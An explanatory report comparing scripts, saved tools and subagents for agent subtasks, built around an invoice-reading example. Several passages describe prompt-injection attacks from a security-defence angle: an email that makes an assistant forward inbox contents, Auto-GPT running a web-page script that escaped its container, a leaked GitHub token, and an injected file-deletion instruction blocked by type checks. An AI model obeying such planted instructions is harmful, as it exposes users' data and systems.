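# When an AI agent should build a simple tool instead of delegating to another agent

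## The means an agent can choose between

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing each action after reading the result of the last one. Most jobs given to agents contain subtasks. For each subtask, an agent can usually call an existing tool, write and run a short program, or start a second agent and delegate the subtask to it. Any of these may produce the right answer, but they differ greatly in how much they leave to a model's judgement during the work.

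### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude agents, describes an agent fixing the failing tests in one file. The agent first runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and they pass. It then writes a sentence of plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop. Nobody set these steps in advance, and the agent could have kept trying if the second test run had failed. Developers can cap the number of rounds or the spending, but neither is capped by default.

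A model's context is everything it has available when it chooses its next step: the instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the output of earlier commands. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vendors charge by the token, and a context can hold only a limited number of them. When the context is nearly full, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, clears old tool output and then summarises the conversation. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that instructions given only in conversation may be lost when this happens.

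A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, runs the model's tool calls and records the run in a trace. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. Permissions are rules in the harness that determine whether a call runs, waits for a person's approval or is blocked. The agent can continue after a blocked call. The model gets a rejection message instead of a result, and according to Anthropic it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

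### A job with 2,000 invoices

To compare the means, suppose a company has 2,000 supplier invoices in a folder and wants an agent to put the total of each one in a spreadsheet. Most of the invoices follow a few regular formats, because a handful of large suppliers send most of them and each supplier's billing software always prints the total in the same place. The rest are free text. One is a letter from an electrician who mentions the amount due halfway down a paragraph, after a deposit that the reader has to subtract. The agent can open the folder and run code, but it does not know at the start which invoices are free text or how many there are.

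### The options, from least agency to most

The list below orders the means by how much a model still has to decide once each is running, from least to most. The least agentic means for a subtask is the first one on the list that does the job adequately.

| Means | Who fixes the steps, and when | What a model decides during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool | The tool's developer, before the agent starts | Nothing inside the tool |
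| One-off script | The agent, when it writes the script | Nothing |
| Script saved as a tool | The agent, once, for all later uses | Nothing inside the tool |
| Script with model calls | The agent, when it writes the script | The answer at each marked point |
| Single model call | The agent, when it writes the prompt | The whole answer, in one pass |
| Subagent | The subagent, one step at a time | Every action, and when to stop |
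| Team of agents | Several agents, one step at a time | Also who does what, and what to pass on |

Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code sets the path and calls models along the way, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. In this range, the dividing line falls between the single model call and the subagent.

A fixed tool has set inputs and behaviour. If the company already had an invoice reader, a function that takes a file and returns a number, the agent could choose which files to pass to it but not how it read them.

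An agent that writes a script makes its decisions before the script runs. It looks at a sample of the invoices, works out where each format puts the total, and writes a program that applies those rules to the whole folder. Writing the program can take a lot of judgement, but it then runs without any, treating every invoice the same way even where that is a mistake. If the agent saves the script, next month's agent can call it as a fixed tool and only has to decide whether it suits the new invoices.

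A script with model calls fixes the order of the steps but leaves some answers open. For the invoices, code would handle the regular formats. Where no rule matched, it would send the text to a model, ask for the total due, and write the reply into the spreadsheet. The model could not open another file or skip ahead. Agentless, a system for repairing software bugs, works in a similar way. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of Agentless and 12 other open-source coding agents, and found that Agentless has ten stages of separate scripts that pass files to one another. In the default setup, the model proposes 20 repairs independently, and the code picks one by majority vote. *Building an internal agent*, an account of one company's in-house system, describes a similar arrangement. It reports that support for subagents was of little use at first, but became "extremely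 useful" once ordinary code could ask a model one specific question and then take back control.

A single model call has no loop and no tools. The agent might paste thirty of the free-text letters into one prompt and ask for thirty totals. Whether this belongs below or above the script with model calls is debatable. A script that calls a model about several hundred invoices leaves more separate judgements to the model, but it limits each one to a narrow question, while the single call leaves the whole answer to the model. For a small subtask, the order of the two could well be reversed.

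A subagent is a separate agent with its own instructions, context and tools. In Claude Code, it normally starts without the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that the first agent writes a message describing the task, and the subagent works from that message and returns a summary. With the free-text invoices, a subagent might open a supplier's contract to settle an ambiguous amount, or search the folder for an earlier letter about the deposit. A script could take those steps only if its author had planned for them. The agent that divides the work, starts the subagents and combines their results is called the orchestrator.

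Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) distinguishes teams from subagents by how long the workers last. A subagent takes one bounded subtask and ends when it has returned a result, while the members of a team keep running, claim tasks from a shared queue and build up knowledge of their own area. In Claude Code, where teams are experimental and off by default, members can also message one another. An invoice team might give each member one group of suppliers for the whole job, and a member that worked out how one electrician words his deposits could tell the others.

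*What are agents?*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ranks the options differently. It grades systems by how far a model's output controls the flow of the program. A plain model call whose answer the program merely processes gets no stars out of three, because the scale measures control over what happens next, not how much of the answer the model supplies. An agent that acts by writing code gets all three stars, the same as one that starts other agents. That grade is for an agent that is free to define new tools and start other agents from inside its code, and a finished script that reads invoices has none of that freedom.

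Working systems also combine these means. Claude Code has a feature called dynamic workflows, in which the model writes a program that starts subagents at set points. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives a small example in which one subagent lists the files in a folder, the program starts another subagent for each file to look for missing login checks, and the program collects the findings. The program controls the loop and the branches and stores the intermediate results. Claude Code makes calls to the clock or to a random-number generator fail inside the program, so that a relaunched run repeats the same requests. Within each subagent, the model still chooses its own steps. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this as Claude writing its own harness for the job. The model chooses the order of the work before the run begins, in code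 that the user can read. A run can start at most 1,000 subagents, so even this approach could not use one for every invoice.

Rombaut found the same mixing among the 13 coding agents. In one, Aider, the user picks the files and runs the searches. In two, code sets the order of the phases and calls the model at fixed points. In nine, the model chooses its own tools and route. In the last, a hybrid, the model chooses within each stage and code controls the moves between stages. Eleven of the 13 combine more than one kind of loop, so labels such as "agent" or "pipeline" are only approximate.

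Vendors' terms are no more reliable. In April 2026 the business software company Salesforce renamed its agents' "topics" to "subagents" without changing how they work, as two of its product managers, Kharrat and van Leuken, explain. Their six-level scale also runs the opposite way, from free reasoning by the model at level one to control by a deterministic script at level six.

### Skills

When an agent needs knowledge rather than help with the work, it can load a skill, which is a file of written instructions. For the invoices, the accounts department might write a page on which suppliers quote prices before tax, how to treat a credit note, and what to do when a letter names two amounts. The agent could hand the unusual invoices to a subagent that already had those instructions, or it could read the page itself and keep everything it had learned about the folder in its context. Anthropic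 suggests skills for reusable instructions that should run in the main conversation rather than in a separate context.

Loading a skill doesn't start a new agent, and the model still chooses each step. The skill gives it better guidance, but the model may follow that guidance badly. Skills also overlap with the other means, because a skill can include instructions to run a script or start subagents. Several of the skills that come with Claude Code can start subagents.

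### Capability, decisions and permissions

Scripts and agents can differ in what they are able to do, how much they decide while they run, and what they have permission to access. These properties vary independently, but people often blur them together by calling an agent "powerful" or a script "simple".

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, makes a similar division. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces harmful actions by model-based systems to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. Autonomy here mainly concerns whether anyone approves a serious action before it takes effect, which is narrower than how many decisions a model makes. The main example is an assistant that summarises a user's email through a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email that tricks the model into searching the inbox and forwarding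 what it finds. The developer can limit functionality by using a plug-in that only reads mail, limit permissions by logging in to the mail service with read-only access, or limit autonomy by making the user press "send" on every message. The 2026 edition of the list keeps the same three elements, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, which backs the project, notes that excessive agency now ranks third and calls it the risk on which expert judgement and incident records match most clearly.

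A script can therefore be dangerous even though it makes no decisions at run time. For example, if the invoice script logs in to the accounts system with the finance director's password, it can approve payments. OWASP describes a milder version, in which a tool for reading data connects to a database through an account that can also change and delete records.

A subagent can have a strong model and few permissions. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, which searches code, usually runs on the same model as the agent that started it, or on another large one, and has no tools for writing or editing files. Anthropic gives the example of a document reviewer with two tools, one for reading files and one for searching them. A subagent with no permissions is possible in principle, but it could do little more than a single model call, and Claude Code usually won't launch a subagent if none of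 its listed tools are usable. In a dynamic workflow, only the subagents have permissions, and the script that directs them cannot open a file or run a command itself.

A list of tools can also be misleading about what a subagent can change. One of the sample subagents in Anthropic's documentation has no tools for writing or editing files but keeps Bash, which runs shell commands and can therefore still overwrite files. For a subagent that should only read a database, the same page adds a script that checks every command before it runs and blocks those containing words such as INSERT or DELETE. OWASP would set the limit in the database, by using an account that cannot change anything, so that the protection does not depend on the model's output.

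## The rule of using no more agency than a task needs

When an agent could do a subtask with either a script or a subagent, one simple rule for choosing is to use no more agency than the task needs, and so always to pick the least agentic option. This could mean that the rule forbids delegation wherever a script would work, that it discourages delegation, or that it only breaks ties between otherwise equal options.

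### Three strengths of the rule

If the rule is a prohibition, an agent must never delegate what a script can do. In the invoice job, the agent would have to write a script for the regular formats, even if using a subagent were more convenient. It could still delegate the electrician's letter, because a script with fixed rules would not find the total in it.

The word "can" makes the prohibition hard to apply, because with enough effort a script can do almost any finite job. The agent could read all 2,000 invoices itself and write a program that prints the totals. That would satisfy the prohibition, but the agent would still have to make every judgement itself, and the program would be useless next month. To be workable, the prohibition has to apply only when a script can do the task adequately, with reasonable effort, and without the agent working out the answers first. Applying those conditions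 takes judgement, so the prohibition is less clear-cut than it looks. It also covers only scripts that call no model. Read literally, it lets the agent give a letter to a subagent even when a script could get the total by asking a model one question.

As a default, the rule lets the agent delegate if it first states a reason in the trace, where a person can read it. "These letters are complicated" would be a poor reason. A better one would be that sixty letters mention deposits whose amounts appear only in earlier correspondence, and that the agent cannot tell in advance which files it will need to open. Someone could check that by looking at a few of the letters. The default restricts the agent very little if people accept any reason, since language models can easily produce plausible ones, but it becomes the prohibition again if people accept only proof that no script would work.

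As a tie-breaker, the rule requires the script when the expected results are equal. Suppose 1,700 of the invoices follow regular formats, and the agent expects a script to get 99.0% of them right and a subagent 99.2%, a difference of three or four invoices. The tie-breaker allows the subagent because the results are not equal. The prohibition requires the script if the accounts department regards 99% as adequate. The default allows the subagent, but the agent would have to record that it was using one to get three or four more totals right, and an accountant could judge whether that was worthwhile.

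An agent's estimates are unlikely to be accurate to a fifth of a percentage point, so a sensible tie-breaker would treat small differences as ties. Someone would have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie, and whether "results" include money, time and risk as well as correct totals. Without those decisions, an agent that slightly overrates subagents would hardly ever apply the tie-breaker.

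### Least privilege and least power

The rule resembles an older one in computing, the principle of least privilege, which is one of eight design principles in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it reduces the interactions among privileged programs and leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

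Permissions and agency vary independently, though, so an agent could respect least privilege completely and still start a subagent it didn't need. A closer precedent for the rule is arguably another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, economy of mechanism, which is to keep a design as simple and small as possible. They argued that flaws that give someone unwanted access don't show up in normal use, so people have to find them by methods such as reading the program line by line, which is practical only if the program is small. A person can read a short invoice script this way before it runs, but not the steps a subagent has yet to choose.

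In 2006, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and Noah Mendelsohn wrote *The Rule of Least Power* for the architecture group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. They advised people to "use the least powerful language suitable for expressing information, constraints or programs" on the web. Berners-Lee's example was weather data. If a site publishes the data in a simple, structured form, other software can search it, combine it with other data or draw a new chart from it. If the site publishes a program that displays the weather, the only way to find out what the program shows may be to run it.

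The same reasoning favours a script over a subagent, because people and other programs can analyse a script before it runs. It also favours less powerful tools over scripts, because a general-purpose programming language is very powerful, and no method can predict in every case what a program written in one will do. For the regular invoices, a less powerful choice would be a table that lists each supplier and where its total appears, with a fixed tool that reads the table. An accountant could correct the table without knowing how to program. An agent that writes a long program where a table would do breaks the rule of least power, even if it delegates nothing.

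One of the older principles requires enough privileges to complete the job, and the other requires a suitable language, so neither justifies using a script that does the work badly.

### OWASP's least agency

This rule is closest to the principle of least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* paraphrases as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The principle accompanied a list of the ten main security risks of AI agents, which OWASP (2025) announced on December 10 to help organisations deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present the list as a development of OWASP's earlier work on excessive agency: "we felt that we have to go deeper into the security aspects".

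That advice is for the people who deploy agents. In *Agentic Security*, a set of slides about the list, Sotiropoulos (2026) tells them, "Don't give agents broad privileges or open-ended tools." He also recommends strict limits on each tool, isolated environments and approval for individual actions. Deployers make these decisions before the agent starts and can enforce them in software. The rule in this report is for the agent, which chooses its means while it works and by then often knows more about the subtask than the deployers do. For example, the company's IT department may not know that some of the invoices are letters, but the agent finds out when it opens the folder.

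An agent's own preference for simple means gives much weaker protection than restricted permissions. If an attacker hides instructions in an invoice and the agent follows them, it may ignore its preference for scripts along with everything else it was told. A read-only account will still prevent it from changing the records. The preference can reduce how much agency a well-behaved agent uses, but deployers can't rely on it to contain an agent that someone else has taken over.

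Scripts are not always the cautious choice, because one of the ten risks on OWASP's list is unexpected code execution, in which agents write or run unsafe code. Sotiropoulos gives the example of Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, which visited a web page containing an instruction to download and run a script. It ran the attacker's commands inside a container, a partly isolated environment, and the commands then escaped to the host computer. To follow the rule by writing a script, an agent needs permission to run its own code, which is the kind of open-ended tool he warns against. A deployer might reasonably remove that tool, leaving the agent to choose between its fixed tools and a subagent.

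OWASP's list also has entries on delegation. In one example, an agent holding a powerful access token for GitHub, a site that stores software projects, passes a task to a less privileged agent and leaks the token to it. An attacker can then get the second agent to publish or delete a private project. So OWASP's work doesn't settle whether a script or a subagent is safer in general. That depends largely on whether the script runs in isolation and which credentials the subagent receives.

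### The dispute over tool AI

People were debating whether AI should act or only advise well before language models could do either. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, partly for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. A tool such as Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought that even a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, and that this would avoid many of the dangers that worried the institute.

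The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. Gwern argued that agents would have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for a person to read their advice and carry it out. Agency would also make a system better at thinking, because it could choose which data to examine, how long to spend on a problem, and when to use a database or another program. A tool that only answers questions from the information it has been given would fall behind even at answering questions. Gwern concluded that any arrangement in which everyone used only tools would be unstable.

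Developers have since moved in the direction Gwern predicted. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for September 2025 record that the company had to add rules for models that act in the world when it launched an agent for ChatGPT. But the dispute was about a slightly different choice. When an agent chooses between a script and a subagent, someone has already decided to use an agent. Karnofsky's tool is an AI whose advice a person reads before acting. An invoice script writes its totals into the spreadsheet before anyone reads them, so it has the safety advantage he described only if someone checks the code or the results.

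Gwern's reply is strongest against the prohibition, which it defeats as a universal rule. If a subagent would do a job noticeably better than an adequate script, a company that forbids delegation loses to one that allows it. For example, a subagent might notice that a supplier had started quoting totals before tax, while the script would keep copying the wrong figure. But the prohibition does no harm where the script is as accurate as the subagent and cheaper, which may well be true of most of the regular invoices.

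The default largely holds, because "a subagent would do this better" is an acceptable reason if the agent can support it. Writing a sentence or two in the trace takes little time and compute compared with running a subagent. Gwern's economic argument becomes relevant again if a person has to approve each reason before the work can continue, since this causes the kind of delay he thought would make tools uncompetitive. Recording the reasons and reviewing a sample later avoids most of that delay, but people then find bad decisions only after the agent has acted on them.

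The reply does not apply to the tie-breaker, at least in principle, because the tie-breaker never gives up an expected improvement. In practice, it could still lead to worse results if training an agent to prefer scripts in ties also made it prefer them when another agent would do better.

Part of Gwern's argument supports using scripts. He listed the ability to use other software as one of agents' advantages, and an agent that writes a program to process 1,700 invoices is using that ability. He showed why it is valuable for an agent to choose the method, but it doesn't follow that the method should usually be another agent.

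### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out OpenAI's intended rules for its models, requires a model acting on someone's behalf to stay within an agreed "scope of autonomy" (OpenAI, 2025). The scope covers which goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, including money spent and data accessed, and when the model must stop and ask. OpenAI compares this to the principle of least privilege. It recommends recording the scope in a form that software can check, such as by listing the permitted tools and the maximum cost. It also requires a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.

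That version includes starting subagents in a short list of high-risk activities, along with hacking, deception, acquiring resources and self-modification. These are "always prohibited unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". Unlike the prohibition, this rule depends on whether someone has given permission, regardless of whether a suitable script exists. An agent with permission could delegate even the regular invoices without breaking this rule, but it would need that permission to start a subagent for the electrician's letter, even if no script could read it.

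A separate principle in the same version comes closer to a preference for simple means. OpenAI tells the model to minimise side effects even within its agreed scope, and counts delegating to a subagent as a side effect because the subagent may cause others. It also notes that even generating text can use up a person's time and money. A model that followed this principle would have some reason to choose the script for the regular invoices even after the user had allowed subagents. The principle therefore supports roughly the tie-breaker, and perhaps a slightly stronger preference for simple means.

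If the model does delegate, OpenAI makes it responsible for keeping its subagents, and any subagents they start, within the same scope. Any changes to that scope, including requests to stop work, apply to all of them, although a later section describes constraints that failed to reach subagents. More generally, OpenAI says the model should consider precautions before taking irreversible actions, such as documenting what it has done and making its work easy for authorised people to monitor and interrupt. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users must keep confirming trivial steps, because users may get used to approving everything. The same could happen to an accountant who had to read a reason for every small delegation.

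OpenAI has since rewritten much of the document. The revision of October 29, 2026 reorganises it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. It also adds guidance on oversight and revises the guidance on side effects. The 2025 wording shows how OpenAI approached delegation when it first wrote rules for agents, but it may no longer apply. OpenAI now advises developers to keep short tasks and dependent steps in the main agent.

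In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values Anthropic wants its models to have. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They accept that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they object that rules fail in situations nobody anticipated, and that training a model on even a narrow behaviour can change its character more broadly. Under the constitution, a Claude model that directs subagents has the role towards them that a business or user normally has towards Claude. It treats what they send back as information and doesn't have to obey any instructions in it.

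None of this is an instruction for Claude to prefer a script, but Askell and Carlsmith think a firm rule is worth its drawbacks when errors would be severe, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. By those standards, reading invoices hardly justifies a prohibition on delegating. A wrong total is usually easy to correct, and the agent learns things about the folder that nobody could have written into a rule. The default fits better because it lets the agent use that knowledge and gives the accountant something to check. If the job also included paying the invoices, the case for a firm rule would be much stronger. A wrong payment may be hard to recover, and a supplier would have an obvious motive to write a letter that persuaded the agent to hand the payment to a less careful subagent.

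## How an agent builds and reuses a simple tool

An agent that has decided to write a script for the invoices must first work out what the script should do. It usually processes a few invoices itself and looks for what they have in common. Then it writes the script and tests it on invoices it has not yet seen. After the run, it deals separately with any invoices the script could not handle and decides whether to keep the script for next month.

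### From a few cases to a tested script

Suppose the agent opens forty invoices from different suppliers and months, and notes each total and where it appears on the page. A smaller sample might mislead it by including only one-page invoices from a supplier whose large orders run to two pages, with a subtotal at the bottom of the first.

The agent then separates what stays the same from what varies. Nearly every regular invoice prints a label followed by an amount, but the label's wording and position depend on the supplier. So the agent can write one function that finds an amount next to a label, and keep each supplier's label in a table.

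Sometimes the commands an agent runs by hand already make up most of the script. In *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools*, Ronacher (2025) gave Claude a tool that runs Python code and asked it to find out why a small program crashed. The agent sent commands to a debugger a few at a time and changed its approach when one failed. By Ronacher's count, this took about 45 seconds and seven tool calls. He then asked the agent to save the commands as a script, which a fresh session ran in one call and under five seconds. The script repeats only one investigation of one program, so it would need inputs, such as the program's name, to help with other crashes.

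The agent should test the script on invoices it didn't use to write the code, since the code may work on the original forty but fail on most others. Suppose the agent picks fifty more regular invoices at random, an accountant supplies the correct totals, and the script gets all fifty right. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if *n* random cases produce no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For fifty invoices that is 6%, or about 100 wrong totals among the 1,700 regular ones. If 300 test invoices produce no errors, the limit falls to 1%, or 17 wrong totals. A random sample can also miss a supplier that sent only five invoices, so the agent should add a few from every format. If it corrects the script after a failed test, it needs new invoices for the next test.

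### Running the script and handling exceptions

The finished program might look like this:

```
for each invoice in folder:
    text   = read(invoice)
    format = find_format(text)        # a row in the supplier table, or none

    if format exists:
        total = read_total(text, format)
        if adds_up(text, total):      # line items plus tax equal the total
            save(invoice, total, "rule")
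            go to next invoice

    answer = ask_model("Give the total due as a number. Reply UNSURE if it
                        depends on anything outside this document.", text)
    if answer is a number:
        save(invoice, answer, "model")
    else:
        add invoice to exceptions
```

The program sends an invoice to the model if it doesn't recognize the format or the total fails the arithmetic check. It records whether each total came from a rule or from the model, so the accountant can check more of the model's totals than the rules'. The exceptions list is for cases that one question to the model can't settle, such as the sixty letters whose deposits appear only in earlier correspondence. The agent can give those to a subagent that can search the folder, or to a person.

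The weakest part is probably the instruction to reply UNSURE. A model may read the electrician's letter, overlook the deposit and return the full amount instead of UNSURE. The agent should test the question on a separate set of letters, just as it tested the rules on a separate set of invoices. It should also check the results for patterns. If twelve of the invoices that went to the model came from the same new supplier, the agent should add a row for that supplier to the table.

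### Research on models that make tools

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a Python function from three worked examples of a task and check it on three more. The cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the function on 240 new problems. Its accuracy at scheduling meetings rose from 18.9% to 100%. On logic puzzles about the order of five objects, it rose from 66.4% to 79.7%, still below the 88.8% GPT-4 achieved by reasoning without a tool.

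Three examples were sometimes too few. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in all five attempts at the logic puzzles when it also had to write the tools, and Cai and colleagues found that such failures came mostly from code that worked only on the examples. They also used a model as a dispatcher to decide whether an existing tool suited a new problem, and it was right about 95% of the time. In their design, a strong model or a person handles unfamiliar problems until there are enough to build another tool.

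*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and saves its programs in a library. The agent saved a program only after a separate GPT-4 instance judged that the program had done its task. For each new task, it retrieved the five programs whose descriptions best matched the task. In a new game world, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in all three trials, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three trials, after an average of 36 rounds. Auto-GPT, another agent, failed all four test tasks on its own but completed three of them at least once when given the library.

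*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that responds to alarms on a warehouse's loading dock. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 checks, such as whether a measurement has crossed a threshold. In the original design, the main agent delegated each check to a subagent, which used 10 to 20 model calls to write new code and query the data each time. The checks and the databases hardly changed, so most of this work was repetition.

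The new system builds a tool for each check in advance. A subagent works through three sample cases, and the system records the subagent's code, the data it received and whether each answer was right. A model reads this record alongside the written procedure and writes a function. The system then tests the function on 100 to 200 cases with known answers. If any fail, the model diagnoses the failures and rewrites the function, for up to three rounds.

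Kujanpää and colleagues counted a tool as successful only if it was right on every one of a separate set of test cases. They measured how much each part of the process contributed:

| What the tool-writing model had | Tools right on every test case |
|---|---|
| Written procedure only | 75.7% |
| Procedure and record of sample cases | 84.9% |
| Procedure and rounds of repair | 89.3% |
| All three | 94.5% |

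The record helped because the procedure left out details that a human reader would fill in, such as the names of data fields and how to treat missing values. Models given only the procedure often rounded a number before comparing it with the threshold, which gave wrong answers for numbers near the threshold.

In live use, having the subagents run saved tools instead of writing new code cut the median response time by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. The tools also made the subagents largely unnecessary. The subagents had kept long stretches of data processing out of the main agent's context, but a tool returns only a verdict and a few details. In a controlled comparison, letting the main agent call the tools directly cut the median time by a further 62%. If a tool raises an error, a subagent takes over that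 one check.

The subagents in the original system were already writing code, so this is evidence for saving code rather than rewriting it. It is weaker evidence about how scripts compare with subagents that read and judge. People had also done much of the hard thinking beforehand. The known answers came from a program that the researchers wrote with warehouse experts, whose logic it used for each check. That program could not run live because it needed complete historical data. Kujanpää and colleagues got 91.8% with five known answers per check, so the method doesn't need thousands of them. They expect its main advantage over hand-written tools to be in maintenance.

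### Keeping, revising and deleting tools

A saved tool is useful only if later agents find it and use it correctly. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes conditions like these in its instructions for an agent that improves other agents' work. That agent, running on GPT-5.4, received 417 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps. It gave each task to a subagent running on the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano. Between batches, it read the grader's feedback and revised the subagents' instructions and tools.

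The instructions told the agent to write a tool only if it would work every time, would help with many tasks rather than just fix one task's failure, and did not duplicate an existing tool. The agent also had to track how subagents used each tool and what errors they ran into. It had to remove any tool that it could not make reliable, that subagents misused or ignored, or that showed no benefit in their traces. The software does not enforce these rules, and tests cannot prove that a tool works every time.

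The system completed 74.2% of tasks on average over six runs, compared with 67.5% for GPT-5.4 nano working on each task alone without learning from the others. A specialised self-improvement system called ACE reached 74.9%, but cost about $116 per run instead of $21. The system's six runs ranged from 64.5% to 79.6%, so small differences between the averages mean little. It is also unclear how much the tools helped, because the agent wrote tools in five runs but rewrote its subagents' instructions in all six, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with and without the tools. The tools supplemented delegation rather than replacing it, since a subagent still did every task.

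*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) describes an agent that collects new tools while it works and sorts them later in a separate stage, because sorting them during a task would slow it down. The system merges similar tools, deletes duplicates and retires those that often fail or that agents rarely use. Rare use is a doubtful reason to retire a tool, because a script for year-end statements may run once a year and still be the best way to do the job.

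At Amazon, every tool has a version number, and the system logs the version, inputs and outputs of each call. A corrected version must pass the test cases and a human review before it goes into service, and engineers can restore the old one by changing a setting. The invoice agent could do something similar by saving the test invoices with the script. When a supplier changed its layout, the agent would edit one row, add a few of the new invoices to the tests and rerun them all.

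### Keeping data out of the model's context

Writing code can be worthwhile even for a one-off job, because code can pass data between tools without sending it through the model. When an agent calls a tool directly, the result goes into its context. To pass that result to another tool, the model has to write it out again.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, describes an agent that downloads a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer record in Salesforce. If the agent calls each tool directly, the transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. The model may also copy it incorrectly. If the agent instead writes a short program to transfer the transcript, the model receives only what the program prints.

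The article's best-known saving, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 (98.7%), comes instead from loading fewer tool descriptions. Many agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside systems, load a description of every available tool before they start. Anthropic proposes storing the descriptions as files so that the agent opens only those it needs, and notes that a search function for tools could serve the same purpose. It doesn't explain how it arrived at either token count. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, comments that it was already widely known that tool descriptions use many tokens, and finds the tokens used to pass results between tools the subtler problem. If an agent loads all of its tool descriptions at the start, the tokens they use are also a reason not to save too many tools.

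Measured savings on whole tasks are smaller. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that letting Claude call tools from code cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal information retrieval test rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. On web research benchmarks, Anthropic reports that performance improved by an average of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens.

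The method suits jobs in which the model needs only a summary. One of Anthropic's examples is checking which of 20 employees have exceeded their travel budgets. A program adds up more than 2,000 expense items and returns only the two or three names. Anthropic considers code less useful for a single quick lookup, or when the model should think about the intermediate results. A script that returned only invoice totals would also hide a note saying that the supplier had changed its bank account. Unlike direct tool calls, the code also needs a secure place to run.

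### Scripts with model calls

The invoice program calls a model at one marked point. In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson explains how his company, Imprint, came to build a system around programs of this kind. Its engineers post proposed code changes in a Slack channel for review, and people often forgot to mark the ones that had been merged. Larson had a model read the last ten messages, look up each change on GitHub and add a "merged" symbol where appropriate. This mostly worked, but the model sometimes marked changes that had not been merged, so nobody reviewed them.

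The task had an exact rule, since GitHub records whether a change has been merged. Larson's team added a setting that determines whether a model or a Python script coordinates a job. The script has the same tools and data the model would have had, and engineers review its code before it is used. The script can start a subagent where judgement is useful, and that subagent may also have full access to the tools. This allows a model more agency than the invoice program does with its single question.

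Larson's team still starts every job with a model in charge, and rewrites the job as a script if the model proves too slow or unreliable. Claude Code can almost always write the script in one attempt. Starting with a model is a practical way to find out which jobs have fixed steps, although people have to put up with the model's mistakes in the meantime. Larson gives no error rates from before or after the rewrite.

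A script can also limit what the model may do when the script calls it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this with types, labels in a programming language that specify what kind of value a piece of code produces. It uses Haskell, where a type can also specify which outside actions the code may take, such as reading a file or sending a message. In the paper's system, ELBA, the developer's program calls the model as an ordinary function with an expected type. The model replies with a small program, which ELBA checks against that type before running it. If the check fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

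Their simplest example is a calculator whose expected type is a whole number. A user might type an instruction to delete all files before working out a sum, and the model might write code that does so. The type check rejects that code because a program of type "whole number" cannot access files. The invoice script could set an expected type for its totals in the same way, and a malicious letter could then only produce a wrong number.

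Some letters require a search of the folder, so the developer could define a type that permits only reading invoices. The model's program may call the model again, which in effect starts a subagent. The subagent inherits its parent's limits, which the parent can tighten but not loosen.

Zhou and colleagues tested these limits under the worst-case assumption that any subagent reading an attacker's text would follow its instructions. All 735 attacks failed against each of four models with the limits in place, while up to 42% succeeded without them. The limits also blocked legitimate work, and one model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 351 tasks under attack instead of 523. Types don't improve accuracy, since a wrong figure of £9,000 is as valid a number as the correct £900.

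### Where tool building fails

Failures that stop the program are the easiest to deal with. At Amazon, one data field had a different type in the live system than in the test system. The subagents had adapted their newly written code to the difference without anyone noticing, but the saved tool raised the same error every time, so engineers could find the cause.

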